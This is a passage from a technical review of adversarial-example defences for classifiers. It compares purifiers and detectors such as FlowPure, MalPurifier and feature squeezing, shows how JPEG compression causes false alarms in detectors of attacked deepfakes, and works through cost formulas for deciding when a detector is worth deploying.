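With the deterministic versions, the classifier labelled slightly more clean images correctly than it did alone, though this is a net figure and some images may still have lost a correct label. Clean accuracy was also nearly unchanged on CIFAR-100, at 80.75% with the PGD version and 80.73% without a purifier. The stochastic version reduced clean accuracy by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 points on CIFAR-100, much as DiffPure did. The blind PGD attack lowered the stochastic version's CIFAR-10 accuracy by less than one more point, so most of its errors on the attacked images came from purification.

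Against attackers who knew about the purifier, the deterministic versions did far worse because they have no random steps to hinder the attacker's calculations. The stochastic version did best against DiffHammer, but it beat DiffPure by only about 2.5 points in tests on 512 images. Collaert and colleagues conclude that no purifier they tested is practical in this setting. Even 43.12% may be too high, because the attacker used a five-step copy of a purifier that takes ten steps.

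The stochastic version also keeps the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Raising the initial noise from 10% to 20% increased its average accuracy against DiffHammer from 32.44% to 43.50% but cut clean accuracy from 92.65% to 85.20%. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports the same pattern for a newer purifier. A stronger setting raised the purifier's robust accuracy against a form of BPDA from 48.17% to 69.08% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.18% to 85.68%.

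### Ten submissions of the same image

The 65% chance given earlier, that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds when each has a 10% chance, comes from the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with p = 0.1 and n = 10. After 22 attempts the chance reaches 90%.

Real images differ in their chance of failure. Under the blind PGD attack, stochastic FlowPure gave a wrong result on 11.19% of attempts. If every image had that chance of failure, only about 31% would survive ten attempts, but 72.79% did. The failures were concentrated in the other 27% of images, which failed on about 41% of their attempts on average. Against an image with a 41% chance of failure, an attacker succeeds within three attempts about 79% of the time, so a limit on attempts would have to be very strict to protect it.

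The same thing happens without an attacker. About a quarter of clean CIFAR-10 images got a wrong label at least once in ten purifications. A legitimate user who can try again may get the right label the second time, but when a system classifies each image only once, there is no way to tell whether that result is reliable.

Resubmitting an input works only against random purifiers, so letting the attacker do it can change which purifier looks better. Against blind PGD attacks on CIFAR-100, DiffPure averaged 60.03% accuracy and FlowPure trained on PGD averaged 52.90%. When the attacker had ten attempts, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 35.23%, while FlowPure's stayed at 52.90%.

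### Attacks that FlowPure did not train on

Collaert and colleagues also tested each version against the individual attacks in AutoAttack, all of them blind. Targeted APGD aims for particular wrong labels. Square uses random search to change blocks of pixels, without gradients.

| Blind attack on CIFAR-10 | Trained on PGD | Trained on Carlini-Wagner | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, L-infinity | 92.07% | 89.20% | 88.91% |
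| Targeted APGD, L-infinity | 81.79% | 87.87% | 88.82% |
| Square, L-infinity | 64.96% | 67.74% | 88.48% |
| Targeted APGD, L2 | 10.00% | 46.66% | 89.14% |

The PGD version repaired the kinds of perturbations it was trained on well but was nearly useless against the targeted L2 attack. That attack's perturbations were probably not large. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, they would be less than a fifth the size of the largest ones in training. FlowPure had most likely learned to undo the patterns that L-infinity attacks produce, and this attack produced a different pattern.

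The stochastic version was correct on 88% to 89% of images in all of these tests, but it damages more clean images. Someone who expects unfamiliar blind attacks would therefore choose the version that most needs a detector to spare benign images. A perfect detector could recover up to 6.2 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. In practice, the detector would also have to recognise unfamiliar attacks.

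Clean accuracy may also suffer on data other than small images. *FMVP* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested FlowPure on videos of human actions, using only clips that the classifier had labelled correctly, so any fall in clean accuracy measures harmful false purification. FlowPure's clean accuracy was 93% to 96%, so 4% to 7% of clean clips lost their correct label. It restored 77% to 82% of clips under blind attacks but only 12% to 16% under DiffHammer.

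Tang and colleagues suspect that FlowPure learns "lazily" because attacked and clean videos are so similar that the network can keep its training error low while hardly changing the input. Their own purifier replaces part of the video with random noise, then fills that part in. Its most general version restored about 32% of clips under DiffHammer, but clean accuracy was still 94%.

### The initial velocity as a detector

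The squared length of FlowPure's velocity at t = 0 can also serve as a detection score. The correct initial velocity is x₁ − x₀, so its squared length equals the squared L2 size of the perturbation. If the network were perfect, an image with every value changed by 8/255 would score about 3, an image with an L2 perturbation of 0.3 would score 0.09, and a clean image would score zero.

The score separated clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images from blind PGD attacks almost perfectly, and it worked better as the perturbations grew. It was weaker against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes smaller perturbations, and the scores of those attacked images overlapped with the scores of clean ones. Another detector, BEYOND, usually did better on that attack. BEYOND makes 50 altered copies of an image, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and checks whether the copies keep the same label and similar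 features.

Tang and colleagues used the initial velocity of their video purifier in the same way. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random attacked clip scores higher than a random clean one, was 0.98 for PGD attacks and 0.79 for Carlini-Wagner attacks. Guessing would give 0.5.

The detector needs almost no extra computation, because FlowPure already calculates this velocity in its first step. A purify-if-flagged system could stop there for unflagged images and skip the other nine steps. FlowPure took 1.20 seconds to purify and classify 64 images, compared with 0.01 seconds for the classifier alone, so a detector could save a lot of time even where it didn't improve accuracy.

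Collaert and colleagues tested the detector only on blind PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, not on the L2 attack that defeated the PGD version. The purifier and detector also share a network, which could make them fail together, as MagNet's reformer and reconstruction-error detector did. If the network does not recognise a perturbation, the initial velocity may be low, so the detector passes the image and the purifier hardly changes it. An attacker who knows the system could try to craft such a perturbation.

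### How MalPurifier learns from benign variation

MalPurifier protects a classifier that labels Android apps as benign or malicious. The classifier represents each app as 10,000 zeros and ones, each recording whether the app has a certain feature, such as a permission or a call to a system function. An attacker can add unused features to malware until it looks benign, without changing what it does.

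The purifier is a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore an original from an altered copy. Its developers trained it on malware with perturbations that grew from none to severe, and on benign apps with small random changes. They flipped each feature of a benign app with a probability of 0.001, or about ten features per app, intending to teach the purifier that small differences between benign apps are normal. Half of the training objective compares the restored features with the originals, and the other half compares the classifier's internal representations of the two.

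The developers used random changes for benign apps because they assumed that attackers alter only malware. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025), however, found that attackers can alter benign Windows programs to trigger a malware alarm about as effectively as they can hide malware. Ten random flips would not prepare a purifier for changes chosen to cause a false alarm.

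The developers tested MalPurifier on two collections of apps, Drebin and Androzoo.

| Without attacks | Drebin, classifier alone | Drebin, with MalPurifier | Androzoo, classifier alone | Androzoo, with MalPurifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.72% | 97.00% | 99.23% | 98.57% |
| Benign apps flagged as malware | 0.51% | 2.55% | 0.32% | 2.30% |
| Malware missed | 8.07% | 7.05% | 1.22% | 0.59% |

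Accuracy fell by 1.72 and 0.66 percentage points, which the paper reports as percentages. These losses understate the harm to benign apps because the system also caught slightly more malware, which offset some of the new false alarms. Out of 10,000 benign apps like those in Drebin, the classifier would flag 51 on its own and 255 with MalPurifier.

The developers consider this rate acceptable and credit the random flips with keeping it low. Their results on clean apps do not establish this, because they do not compare MalPurifier with the same purifier trained without the flips. The flips may have helped, but even with them the purifier did not learn to leave benign apps alone.

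### Detector-based defences for malware

The same tests included four defences with detectors. DNN+ adds a class for attacked apps. KDE checks whether the classifier's internal activations are close to those of normal apps, and FD-VAE uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error. PAD-SMA trains its classifier and detector on a mixture of attacks. The last two columns give each defence's lowest accuracy on attacked malware across 17 white-box attacks.

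| Defence | Benign apps flagged, Drebin | Benign apps flagged, Androzoo | Lowest accuracy, Drebin | Lowest accuracy, Androzoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN+ | 0.54% | 0.05% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| KDE | 0.53% | 0.15% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FD-VAE | 1.14% | 11.26% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| PAD-SMA | 1.70% | 0.90% | 77.4% | 40.4% |
| MalPurifier | 2.55% | 2.30% | 90.9% | 97.4% |

MalPurifier looks much more robust than the others, but the attacks on it were probably weak. On Drebin, 11 of the 17 attacks left its accuracy at 95.08%, the same as with no attack, and four others raised it. An attacker who knows the whole defence should be able to lower its accuracy at least a little.

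*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) presents an attack designed for binary features. PAD-SMA had kept its accuracy above 83.45% against 15 gradient-based attacks, but the new attack beat it 94.56% of the time when it could change any number of features, and 36.34% of the time with at most ten changes. It beat DNN+, KDE and two other defences with detectors more than 90% of the time with at most ten changes. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not test MalPurifier, so its robust accuracy could fall just as far.

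False alarm rates also vary widely between studies. PAD-SMA flagged 10.43% of benign apps in the 2025 tests, compared with 1.70% and 0.90% in MalPurifier's tests. Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, argue that comparing the reported accuracies of Android malware detectors is practically meaningless unless the researchers used exactly the same apps. Their simple classifier, which used only package names, did about as well as leading systems.

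### Unknown and very large attacks

FlowPure's results weaken the case for a detector when the attacker does not know about the purifier and uses a kind of attack it was trained on. The deterministic versions leave clean CIFAR images alone without a detector, and they repair most of these attacks. But their training did not include perturbations much above 13/255. For larger perturbations, refusing images with very high velocity scores may work better than repairing them, because the score becomes more reliable as PGD perturbations grow. Collaert and colleagues did not build such a system.

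The score is less likely to help when an attack is both large and unfamiliar. FlowPure's deterministic versions learned to reverse perturbations added pixel by pixel, so they may fail against the blur, warping and patches that Nan and colleagues studied. Adding random noise doesn't fully solve the problem either. When *TARO* (2026) tested diffusion purifiers against the smooth perturbations that Kassis and colleagues developed, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 0.0%, although two newer purifiers did better.

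A large manipulation can make malware look more like a normal app. In a mimicry attack, the attacker adds features copied from benign apps. MalPurifier labelled at most 60% of these apps correctly, and it did worse when the attacker copied from more benign apps. Its developers explain that the purifier tends to restore such malware as a benign app. Adding a detector may not solve this, because mimicry moves malware closer to normal apps. On Drebin, the KDE detector stopped 91.93% of malware altered by an L-infinity attack, whose large changes left the apps far from normal ones, but it stopped none of the malware altered by several attacks that changed one feature at a time.

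PAD-SMA gives the best evidence that a detector can still be worth having. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi found that its detector flagged 96.68% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it, but every attack it missed fooled the classifier. When informed attackers could make unlimited changes, PAD-SMA did only slightly better than AT-MaxMA, an adversarially trained classifier with no detector. The attack succeeded against AT-MaxMA 96.62% of the time. With at most ten changes, PAD-SMA did worse than AT-MaxMA, and the attack succeeded 36.34% of the time compared with 23.32%.

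## How ordinary compression confuses a detector of attacked images

Phones, messaging apps and social networks compress most photographs that people share. A detector can mistake this compression for an attack, and a test with only clean and attacked images will not reveal the problem. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) filtered each image slightly and measured how far a classifier's output moved. At best, this measurement separated attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly, but their first combined score did no better than chance at separating attacked images from compressed photographs.

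In work on deepfakes, a "detector" is a model that tells fake pictures from real ones. Here that model is called the classifier, and "detector" means the component that decides whether someone has attacked the image. The classifier may wrongly label a genuine photograph as fake, and the detector may wrongly label it as attacked.

### Feature squeezing

The idea of filtering an image to expose an attack goes back to *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017). Images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and attackers can exploit the excess. A feature-squeezing detector removes some of that detail with a fixed filter and compares the classifier's predictions before and after. MagNet's divergence detectors work similarly but use a trained autoencoder instead of a fixed filter.

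One of the filters reduces the number of shades in each colour. Another, the median filter, replaces each pixel value with the median of the values in a small window around it. If a window holds 50, 50, 51, 51, 52, 52, 53, 53 and 90, with the 90 in the centre, the centre becomes 52. A mean filter would make it about 56, because the outlier raises the average.

Xu and colleagues compute a score from 0 to 2 by adding up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. With several filters, they take the highest score. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of legitimate training images raise a false alarm. Against attackers who did not know about the detector, it caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false alarm rates of 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. It caught only 21% of successful one-step attacks on CIFAR-10, perhaps because their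 perturbations were too large for the filters to remove.

The filters also disturb benign images. A 2-by-2 median filter lowered accuracy on legitimate CIFAR-10 images from 94.84% to 89.29%. To keep false alarms to 5% with that filter, Xu and colleagues had to set the threshold at 1.13 out of 2, compared with 0.003 on MNIST.

An attacker who knew about the MNIST detector evaded it 68% of the time with no limit on the perturbation. Randomising one of the filters cut this rate to 17%, but an attacker who allowed for the randomness raised it to 46.5%. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still uses the method, applying it to medical scans with random noise in place of a filter.

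### A score for attacked deepfakes

Kim and colleagues entered a 2026 competition on making and spotting deepfakes. They generated 1,002 fake faces and changed each pixel value by up to 2/255 so that deepfake classifiers would label the faces as real. In their own tests, this fooled 15 of 17 classifiers at least 95% of the time. They then looked for a way to detect the attack.

Their first score is

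Δ = logit(p(T(x))) − logit(p(x)), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)),

p is the classifier's probability that the image is fake, and T is a 3-by-3 median filter. Here is how it would work on three invented images.

| Image | Probability of "fake" before filtering | After filtering | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked deepfake | 0.02 | 0.90 | 6.09 |
| Untouched photograph | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Compressed photograph | 0.02 | 0.30 | 3.04 |

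With a threshold of 2, the detector flags the attack and passes the untouched photograph, but it also flags the compressed photograph. Raising the threshold to 4 removes that false alarm, but the detector then misses any attack that scores between 2 and 4.

The study reports AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which Tang and colleagues also used for their video detector. If two attacked images score 6 and 3 and two unattacked images score 4 and 1, the attacked image scores higher in three of the four pairs of one attacked and one unattacked image, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a figure below 0.5 means the unattacked images tend to score higher.

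### One median filter

The first experiment used 100 images in each of five categories: real photographs, clean fakes, real photographs compressed as JPEGs at quality 80, fakes attacked to fool the ForAda classifier, and fakes attacked to fool the SigLIP+DINOv2 classifier. JPEG quality goes up to 100, and lower numbers mean heavier compression. Kim and colleagues measured the score on the two classifiers from their competition entry.

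| Classifier used for the score | Classifier the attack targeted | AUROC against clean fakes | AUROC against compressed photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP+DINOv2 | SigLIP+DINOv2 | 0.997 | 0.834 |
| SigLIP+DINOv2 | ForAda | 0.872 | 0.225 |
| GenD-DINOv3 | SigLIP+DINOv2 | 0.384 | 0.385 |
| GenD-DINOv3 | ForAda | 0.481 | 0.496 |

The score worked best on the classifier that the attacker had targeted. When the score was computed with SigLIP+DINOv2 but the attack targeted ForAda, compressed photographs scored higher than attacked images about 78% of the time. Combining the two classifiers gave an AUROC of 0.53 for distinguishing attacked images from compressed photographs. With 100 images in each group, chance can easily shift the AUROC by 0.08, so 0.53 is indistinguishable from guessing.

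The clean images in the AUROC comparison were fakes and the compressed ones were real photographs, so some of the drop from 0.997 to 0.834 may come from that difference rather than from compression. A separate result for the uncompressed photographs would have settled this, but the study doesn't give one.

### Why compression looks like an attack

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the finest patterns in each block coarsely or drops them. This leaves small errors in the fine detail and at the edges of the blocks. An attack also changes fine detail, and a median filter smooths away some of the changes from either source. Deepfake classifiers probably rely on fine traces left by image generators, so filtering can shift their output whether the image was compressed or attacked. The detector's score measures only the size of that shift, so a compressed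 image can be mistaken for an attacked one.

An earlier detector in the same study gives more direct evidence that compression causes false alarms. It cropped each image in three ways and recorded how the outputs of eight deepfake classifiers changed. A model trained on these 24 changes separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.981. But when Kim and colleagues altered 20 real photographs in various ways, the pattern of changes for JPEG compression was very close to that for an attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.67 to 0.77 for blur.

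On the competition's test images, the false alarm rate rose steeply with compression.

| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

The organisers did not release the images' compression history, so Kim and colleagues estimated quality from visible block edges. Some images are probably in the wrong row, but these errors are unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference.

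### Several filters combined

Different filters affect compressed and attacked images differently, so the second experiment combined three: a 5-by-5 median filter, a reduction to 16 shades per colour, and a slight blur. Kim and colleagues measured how far each filter moved the features in one internal layer of GenD-DINOv3. They included the change in the classifier's final output as a fourth number, then trained a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the four.

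The AUROC was 0.998 against photographs compressed at quality 80 and 0.932 against all unattacked images. The weights were −2.01 for the median filter, −1.96 for the reduced shades, +1.41 for the blur and +1.21 for the output. An image that moves by one unit on all four measures scores −1.35, so a large overall movement no longer counts as a sign of attack. The detector instead relies on how much the image moves under one filter compared with the others.

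Kim and colleagues say that the median filter and the reduced shades remove the attack's fine detail but mostly leave JPEG errors unchanged. This explanation is doubtful because it would suggest positive weights for those two filters. The four measures probably overlap, which makes their individual weights hard to interpret.

Fitting this detector's logistic regression also requires examples of attacks, whereas feature squeezing needs only legitimate images to set its threshold. An operator would have to refit the regression for each classifier and each source of images.

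### Six deepfake classifiers

In the third experiment, Kim and colleagues looked for a simpler score that would need no fitted weights. They compared six deepfake classifiers built on the same pretrained image model, CLIP, and expected the score to work best where training had changed CLIP least. They trained three of the classifiers themselves, changing none of CLIP's parameters in one, about 1% in another, and nearly all in the third. The other three were public models.

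They also used the classifier's raw logits instead of converting its probabilities back into logits. When a classifier is almost certain, its probability is so close to 0 or 1 that the conversion loses most of any change. With the classifier that left CLIP unchanged, the median filter moved attacked images by an average of 31.06 logits and real ones by 0.85. After conversion, the 31.06 shrank to 0.30. MagNet's designers used a temperature for much the same problem. The first experiment's score went through this conversion, so it may have understated what a median filter can do.

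The new score is the absolute change in the logit. It worked best with EFFORT, a classifier described in *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2024). EFFORT splits CLIP's weights into a part that stays fixed during training and a part that learns to recognise forgeries. The table gives the AUROC with EFFORT on four sources of attacked images.

| Source of attacked images | No compression, one filter | JPEG quality 80, one filter | JPEG quality 80, four filters |
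|---|---|---|---|
| The team's competition entry | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Other AI-generated images | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Face swaps | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Altered expressions | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The results did not follow the expected pattern. Leaving CLIP unchanged gave the second-best results overall, but changing 1% of the parameters worked worse than changing nearly all of them. The reason for EFFORT's lead is unknown. The team's own attack had targeted EFFORT and 11 other classifiers, which probably helps explain the 0.98, since the first experiment's score also worked best on a targeted classifier. But EFFORT also led on the other three sources, where the attacks had targeted other models.

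Combining four filters recovered less than half of the detection performance lost to compression. Without compression, the 3-by-3 median filter had the largest weight. At JPEG quality 80, its weight fell to almost nothing and the 5-by-5 filter had the largest weight, presumably because compression had already removed the finest detail.

Heavier compression removed the signal. For face swaps, the AUROC fell from 0.85 at quality 95 to 0.69 at quality 80 and 0.47 at quality 70. No combination of filters worked at quality 70 or below. Ordinary sharing can compress images this much. *TrueFake* (2025), a collection of real and fake images shared on social networks, estimates that Facebook uses JPEG qualities from 61 to 92.

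Compression may hide an attack from the detector without making it harmless. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested attacks on a different group of AI-image classifiers. Light compression weakened the attacks slightly, but the attacked fake images generally still fooled the classifiers.

### Small samples and familiar attacks

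Another of the study's detectors measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of ordinary images. In a trial with 100 images per category, its AUROC was 1.000, even against compressed photographs, but on the full test set it caught none of the 1,002 attacked images. The full set was more varied, so the distances were nearly seven times greater and the decision rule learned in the trial no longer worked. Kim and colleagues report no full-scale test of the combined-filter detector on GenD-DINOv3, so it too might fail on the full test set, despite its score of 0.998.

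The EFFORT score needs a threshold, though not a model of ordinary images. The study reports only AUROCs for it, so its false alarm rate in use is unknown. The compressed tests also seem to compare compressed attacks with compressed benign images. A real system would receive a mixture, including uncompressed attacks and heavily compressed photographs, so its task would be closer to the comparison that gave 0.53.

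The attacks were one-step and many-step gradient methods, and none was designed to keep the score low. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker who targeted EFFORT might fool both the classifier and the detector.

### False alarms from other processing

Other detectors have similar trouble with benign processing. ADP's detector seems to have flagged noisy photographs that nobody had attacked. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) built a detector that checks for inconsistencies between a classifier's layers and between its predictions for slightly altered copies of an image. They set its threshold for a false alarm rate of 5% on clean CIFAR-10 images, then tried it on processed ones. The rate stayed near 5% for changes in brightness and contrast, but rose to 6.46% for blur, 35.00% for noise and 78.78% for pixelation. They did not include JPEG compression in this test.

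Setting a new threshold on images with the same processing brought every rate back to about 5%. This works if all the inputs were processed the same way. If they weren't, a threshold high enough for pixelated images would let through more attacks on unprocessed ones. An operator could estimate how each image had been processed and choose a threshold to match, but an attacker could then pixelate an image to get the higher threshold.

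### Rejecting or purifying the flagged images

At the cropping detector's measured rates, a system that rejected flagged images would refuse about 67 of every 1,000 genuine photographs at quality 90 or above, and 431 of every 1,000 at qualities in the 60s. This would mainly affect people whose pictures had passed through an app that compresses heavily. The classifiers' own mistakes would add to these refusals. The team's competition entry, which had no attack detector, correctly labelled only 43% and 57% of the real images in two test sets.

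Purifying the flagged images would usually do less harm than rejecting them. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a 2-by-2 median filter lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.55 points. If it lowered accuracy on the 431 flagged photographs by the same amount, about 24 would lose a correct label, whereas rejection would leave all 431 without a label. But a detector based on filtering flags the images whose predictions change most when filtered, so purifying them with the same filter would probably do well above average damage.

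## Which deployments justify a detector

Whether a detector is worthwhile depends on how common and damaging attacks are, and on whether attackers can evade it. Test results for the systems described so far are enough for a rough calculation.

### The systems compared

In the table, "benign cost" is the loss compared with the same classifier without a defense. "Stopped" means the system either labelled the attacked image correctly or refused it.

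| System | Design | Benign cost | Attacker knows only the classifier | Attacker also knows about the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet, CIFAR-10 | Reject-then-purify | 3.8 points of accuracy | 76–100% stopped; 20% in a later test | None stopped |
| DSVDD-AE, CIFAR-10 | Reject-then-purify | 14.9 points of accuracy | 79% stopped | 30% stopped |
| FaceGuard, faces | Purify-if-flagged | 0.01 points of genuine matches | 77% of attacked pairs matched | Not tested |
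| ADP with detector, CIFAR-10 | Purify-if-flagged | 0.06 points of accuracy | Not reported | 70% correct, but the attack ignored the detector |
| ADP without detector, CIFAR-10 | Purify-all | 9.7 points of accuracy | 84% correct | 70% correct; 34% in later tests |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Purify-all | 5.8 points of accuracy | 89% correct | 41% correct |
| FlowPure trained on PGD, CIFAR-10 | Purify-all | None | 10–92% correct, depending on the attack | 1% correct |
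| IWMF-Diff, faces | Purify-all | 2.9 points more users rejected | 84–97% of impersonations refused | 23% refused |
| MalPurifier, Android apps | Purify-all | 2.0 points more benign apps flagged | Not reported | At least 91% of malware caught, but the attacks were probably weak |

The table can't be used to rank the systems because they were tested on different data and attacks. The two purify-if-flagged systems barely affect performance on benign inputs, but neither has been tested against an attacker who tries to evade its detector. ADP offers the cleanest comparison because Yoon and colleagues tested the same purifier with and without a detector.

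### Purifying everything or only what the detector flags

Suppose attackers alter a share p of all inputs, and the detector has a false alarm rate of f and a miss rate of m. The classifier's accuracy on benign inputs is A₀ without purification and A₁ with it, and its accuracy on attacked inputs is R₀ without purification and R with it. An error on an attacked input is k times as harmful as an error on a benign one.

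If one benign error counts as one unit, the expected cost per input of a purify-all system is

(1 − p)(1 − A₁) + k p (1 − R),

and that of a purify-if-flagged system is

(1 − p)[f(1 − A₁) + (1 − f)(1 − A₀)] + k p [(1 − m)(1 − R) + m(1 − R₀)].

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain from using the detector to decide what to purify:

(1 − p)(1 − f)(A₀ − A₁) − k p m (R − R₀).

The first term is the benefit to benign inputs that skip purification. The second is the cost of attacks that the detector misses and the purifier would have repaired. The two are equal when p is

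(1 − f)(A₀ − A₁) / [(1 − f)(A₀ − A₁) + k m (R − R₀)].

If attacks are rarer than this, purify-if-flagged does better, and if they are more common, purify-all does.

For ADP on CIFAR-10, A₀ is 95.80%, A₁ is 86.14%, R is 70.01% and R₀ is zero. Yoon and colleagues do not report f or m, so the 5% and 10% used here are illustrative.

| Break-even share of attacked inputs | k = 1 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
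| Detector misses 10% of attacks | 57% | 1.3% |
| Detector misses every attack | 12% | 0.13% |

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are attacks and the detector misses 10% of them. Compared with purifying everything, using the detector prevents about 909 errors on benign inputs and allows 7 more attacks to succeed. The detector is worth using unless a successful attack does more than about 130 times as much harm as an error on a benign input.

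The formula assumes that unflagged inputs skip purification altogether, which may not be true of ADP. It also assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the purifier's, which is probably untrue of detectors based on filtering. It treats all benign errors as equally serious, ignores the resources needed to run both components, and assumes that attackers behave the same way under either design.

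R₀ is for the preprocessor-blind attack, while R is for BPDA. Using the blind attack for both raises R to 83.93% and lowers the break-even shares in the first row to 52% and 1.1%. Using the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues later measured for R raises the shares to 73% and 2.7%. A weaker purifier makes the detector easier to justify, because skipping purification on a missed attack loses less accuracy.

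False alarms matter little in this design because most wrongly flagged images keep their label after purification. In the competition test by Kim and colleagues, the false alarm rate f averaged about 27% over all compression levels. Raising f from 5% to 27% lowers the break-even share at k = 100 only from 1.3% to 1.0%. Misses do much more harm. If 1% of inputs are attacks and k is 100, the operator should accept up to 7 more percentage points of false alarms to cut the miss rate by one point. A system that purifies flagged inputs should therefore usually have a much lower threshold than one that refuses them.

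### When the attacker chooses the inputs

Average accuracy can make an undefended system look best. In the ADP example, if one input in 1,000 is an attack, the undefended classifier is right 95.70% of the time even though every attack on it succeeds, while the purify-all system is right 86.12% of the time.

The formula can mislead in the same way if the operator fills it with test-set averages. The share of attacks, p, will probably rise once people learn that attacks work, and the miss rate depends on which attack they choose. FaceGuard missed 0.08% of attacked faces overall but 0.48% of warped ones, so an attacker who knew this would send warped faces. An attacker facing MagNet would likewise aim for the dip between repair and detection.

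R is also an average over attacked images. Even if a purifier repairs 70% of them, an attacker with a copy of the system can try many images in private and submit only one that the purifier fails to repair. R may therefore be close to zero for the images actually submitted, and in some systems the attacker needs only one success.

An operator should therefore rely on the second row of the table wherever attackers can learn about the detector. Tramèr's theorem also shows that a detector that withstands every attack is nearly as hard to build as a robust classifier. If every attack evades the detector, a purify-if-flagged system is no safer than the classifier alone.

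Lightly purifying unflagged images limits this risk, but the amount of noise matters. ADP's detector is meant to give these images noise of 0.05. Doubling that to 0.10 raised robust accuracy against BPDA from 6.08% to 41.06% and barely lowered clean accuracy. If every attack evades the detector, the break-even share at k = 1 would be about 19% with noise of 0.10, compared with 10% at 0.05. Yoon and colleagues did not test a detector with noise of 0.10, so this is an inference from their results for each noise level.

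### One attack in 10,000 inputs

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, 100 of them attacks, and its detector has a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. The detector catches 90 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about one flagged input in 112 is an attack. The next table compares the possible responses, again using ADP's accuracies.

| Response | Correct benign answers lost | Successful attacks, 10% missed | Successful attacks, all missed |
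|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Purify everything | 96,600 | 30 | 30 |
| Purify flagged inputs only | 970 | 37 | 100 |
| Refuse flagged inputs, leave the rest | 9,600 | 10 | 100 |
| Refuse flagged inputs, purify the rest | 105,200 | 3 | 30 |
| Send flagged inputs to a person, leave the rest | Few, if reviewers are accurate | 10 | 100 |

If the detector works as described and no reviewers are available, the best response depends on k. Below about 15, no defence is best. Between 15 and about 320, purifying only the flagged inputs is best, and from there to about 13,700, refusing them is best. Above that, attacks do so much damage that the operator should refuse flagged inputs and purify all the others. If every attack evades the detector, no defence is better when k is below about 1,400, and purifying everything is better above that.

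Human review avoids most of the harm to benign users, but someone has to look at 10,089 inputs, which would take 84 hours at 30 seconds each. Reviewers only have to label the picture correctly, not notice the perturbation, and a slight perturbation should not fool them. But they would see about 111 false alarms for every attack and might start approving everything.

A commercial phishing detector described by NIST offers a rough comparison. It analyses images of web pages and sends uncertain cases to security analysts. Researchers examined 4,600 of these cases and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than calculated perturbations. The product's only detector of adversarial inputs was the classifier's uncertainty, which suggests that an operator with analysts available could start by sending them uncertain cases.

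In the million-input example, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.009% for half of the flagged inputs to be attacks. FaceGuard's was 0.31%. Such a low rate is also difficult to verify, because an operator would need about 33,000 benign test inputs with no false alarms to be 95% confident of it.

### Perturbations too large to repair

Catching a brute-force attack helps only if the system can refuse the image or send it to a person, because the purifier cannot repair it.

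The gain from adding refusals to a purify-all system is

k p (1 − m)(1 − R) − (1 − p) f A₁,

if refusing a benign input costs as much as mislabelling it and refusing an attack costs nothing. R falls as perturbations grow, so refusals become more valuable. IWMF-Diff accepted 6.6% of APGD attack photographs when each pixel value could change by 0.03, and 37.2% at a limit of 0.06. With k = 100, a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, refusals would be worthwhile if at least one login in about 600 were an attack at the lower limit. At the higher limit, one in about 3,500 would be enough.

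This assumes that the miss rate stays the same as the perturbation grows. Meng and Chen found large perturbations easier to detect, as did Deb and colleagues, but smooth changes and warped faces can be large and still go undetected. An operator who expects large perturbations should measure the detector's miss rate on several kinds of them before relying on refusals.

### Computing time and delay

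A detector can save a great deal of computing even where it does nothing for accuracy. By Nie and colleagues' timings, classifying a million small images with DiffPure would take one V100 processor about 122 days. If the system purified only the 10,089 flagged images in the example, those would take about 30 hours and classifying the rest about 15, plus the time to run the detector. To include this saving in the formula, let c be the cost of one purification, measured in benign errors. The detector then gains a further

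c[(1 − p)(1 − f) + p m],

minus its own running cost. For a purifier that leaves clean accuracy unchanged, as FlowPure's PGD version did on CIFAR-10, this is the only gain.

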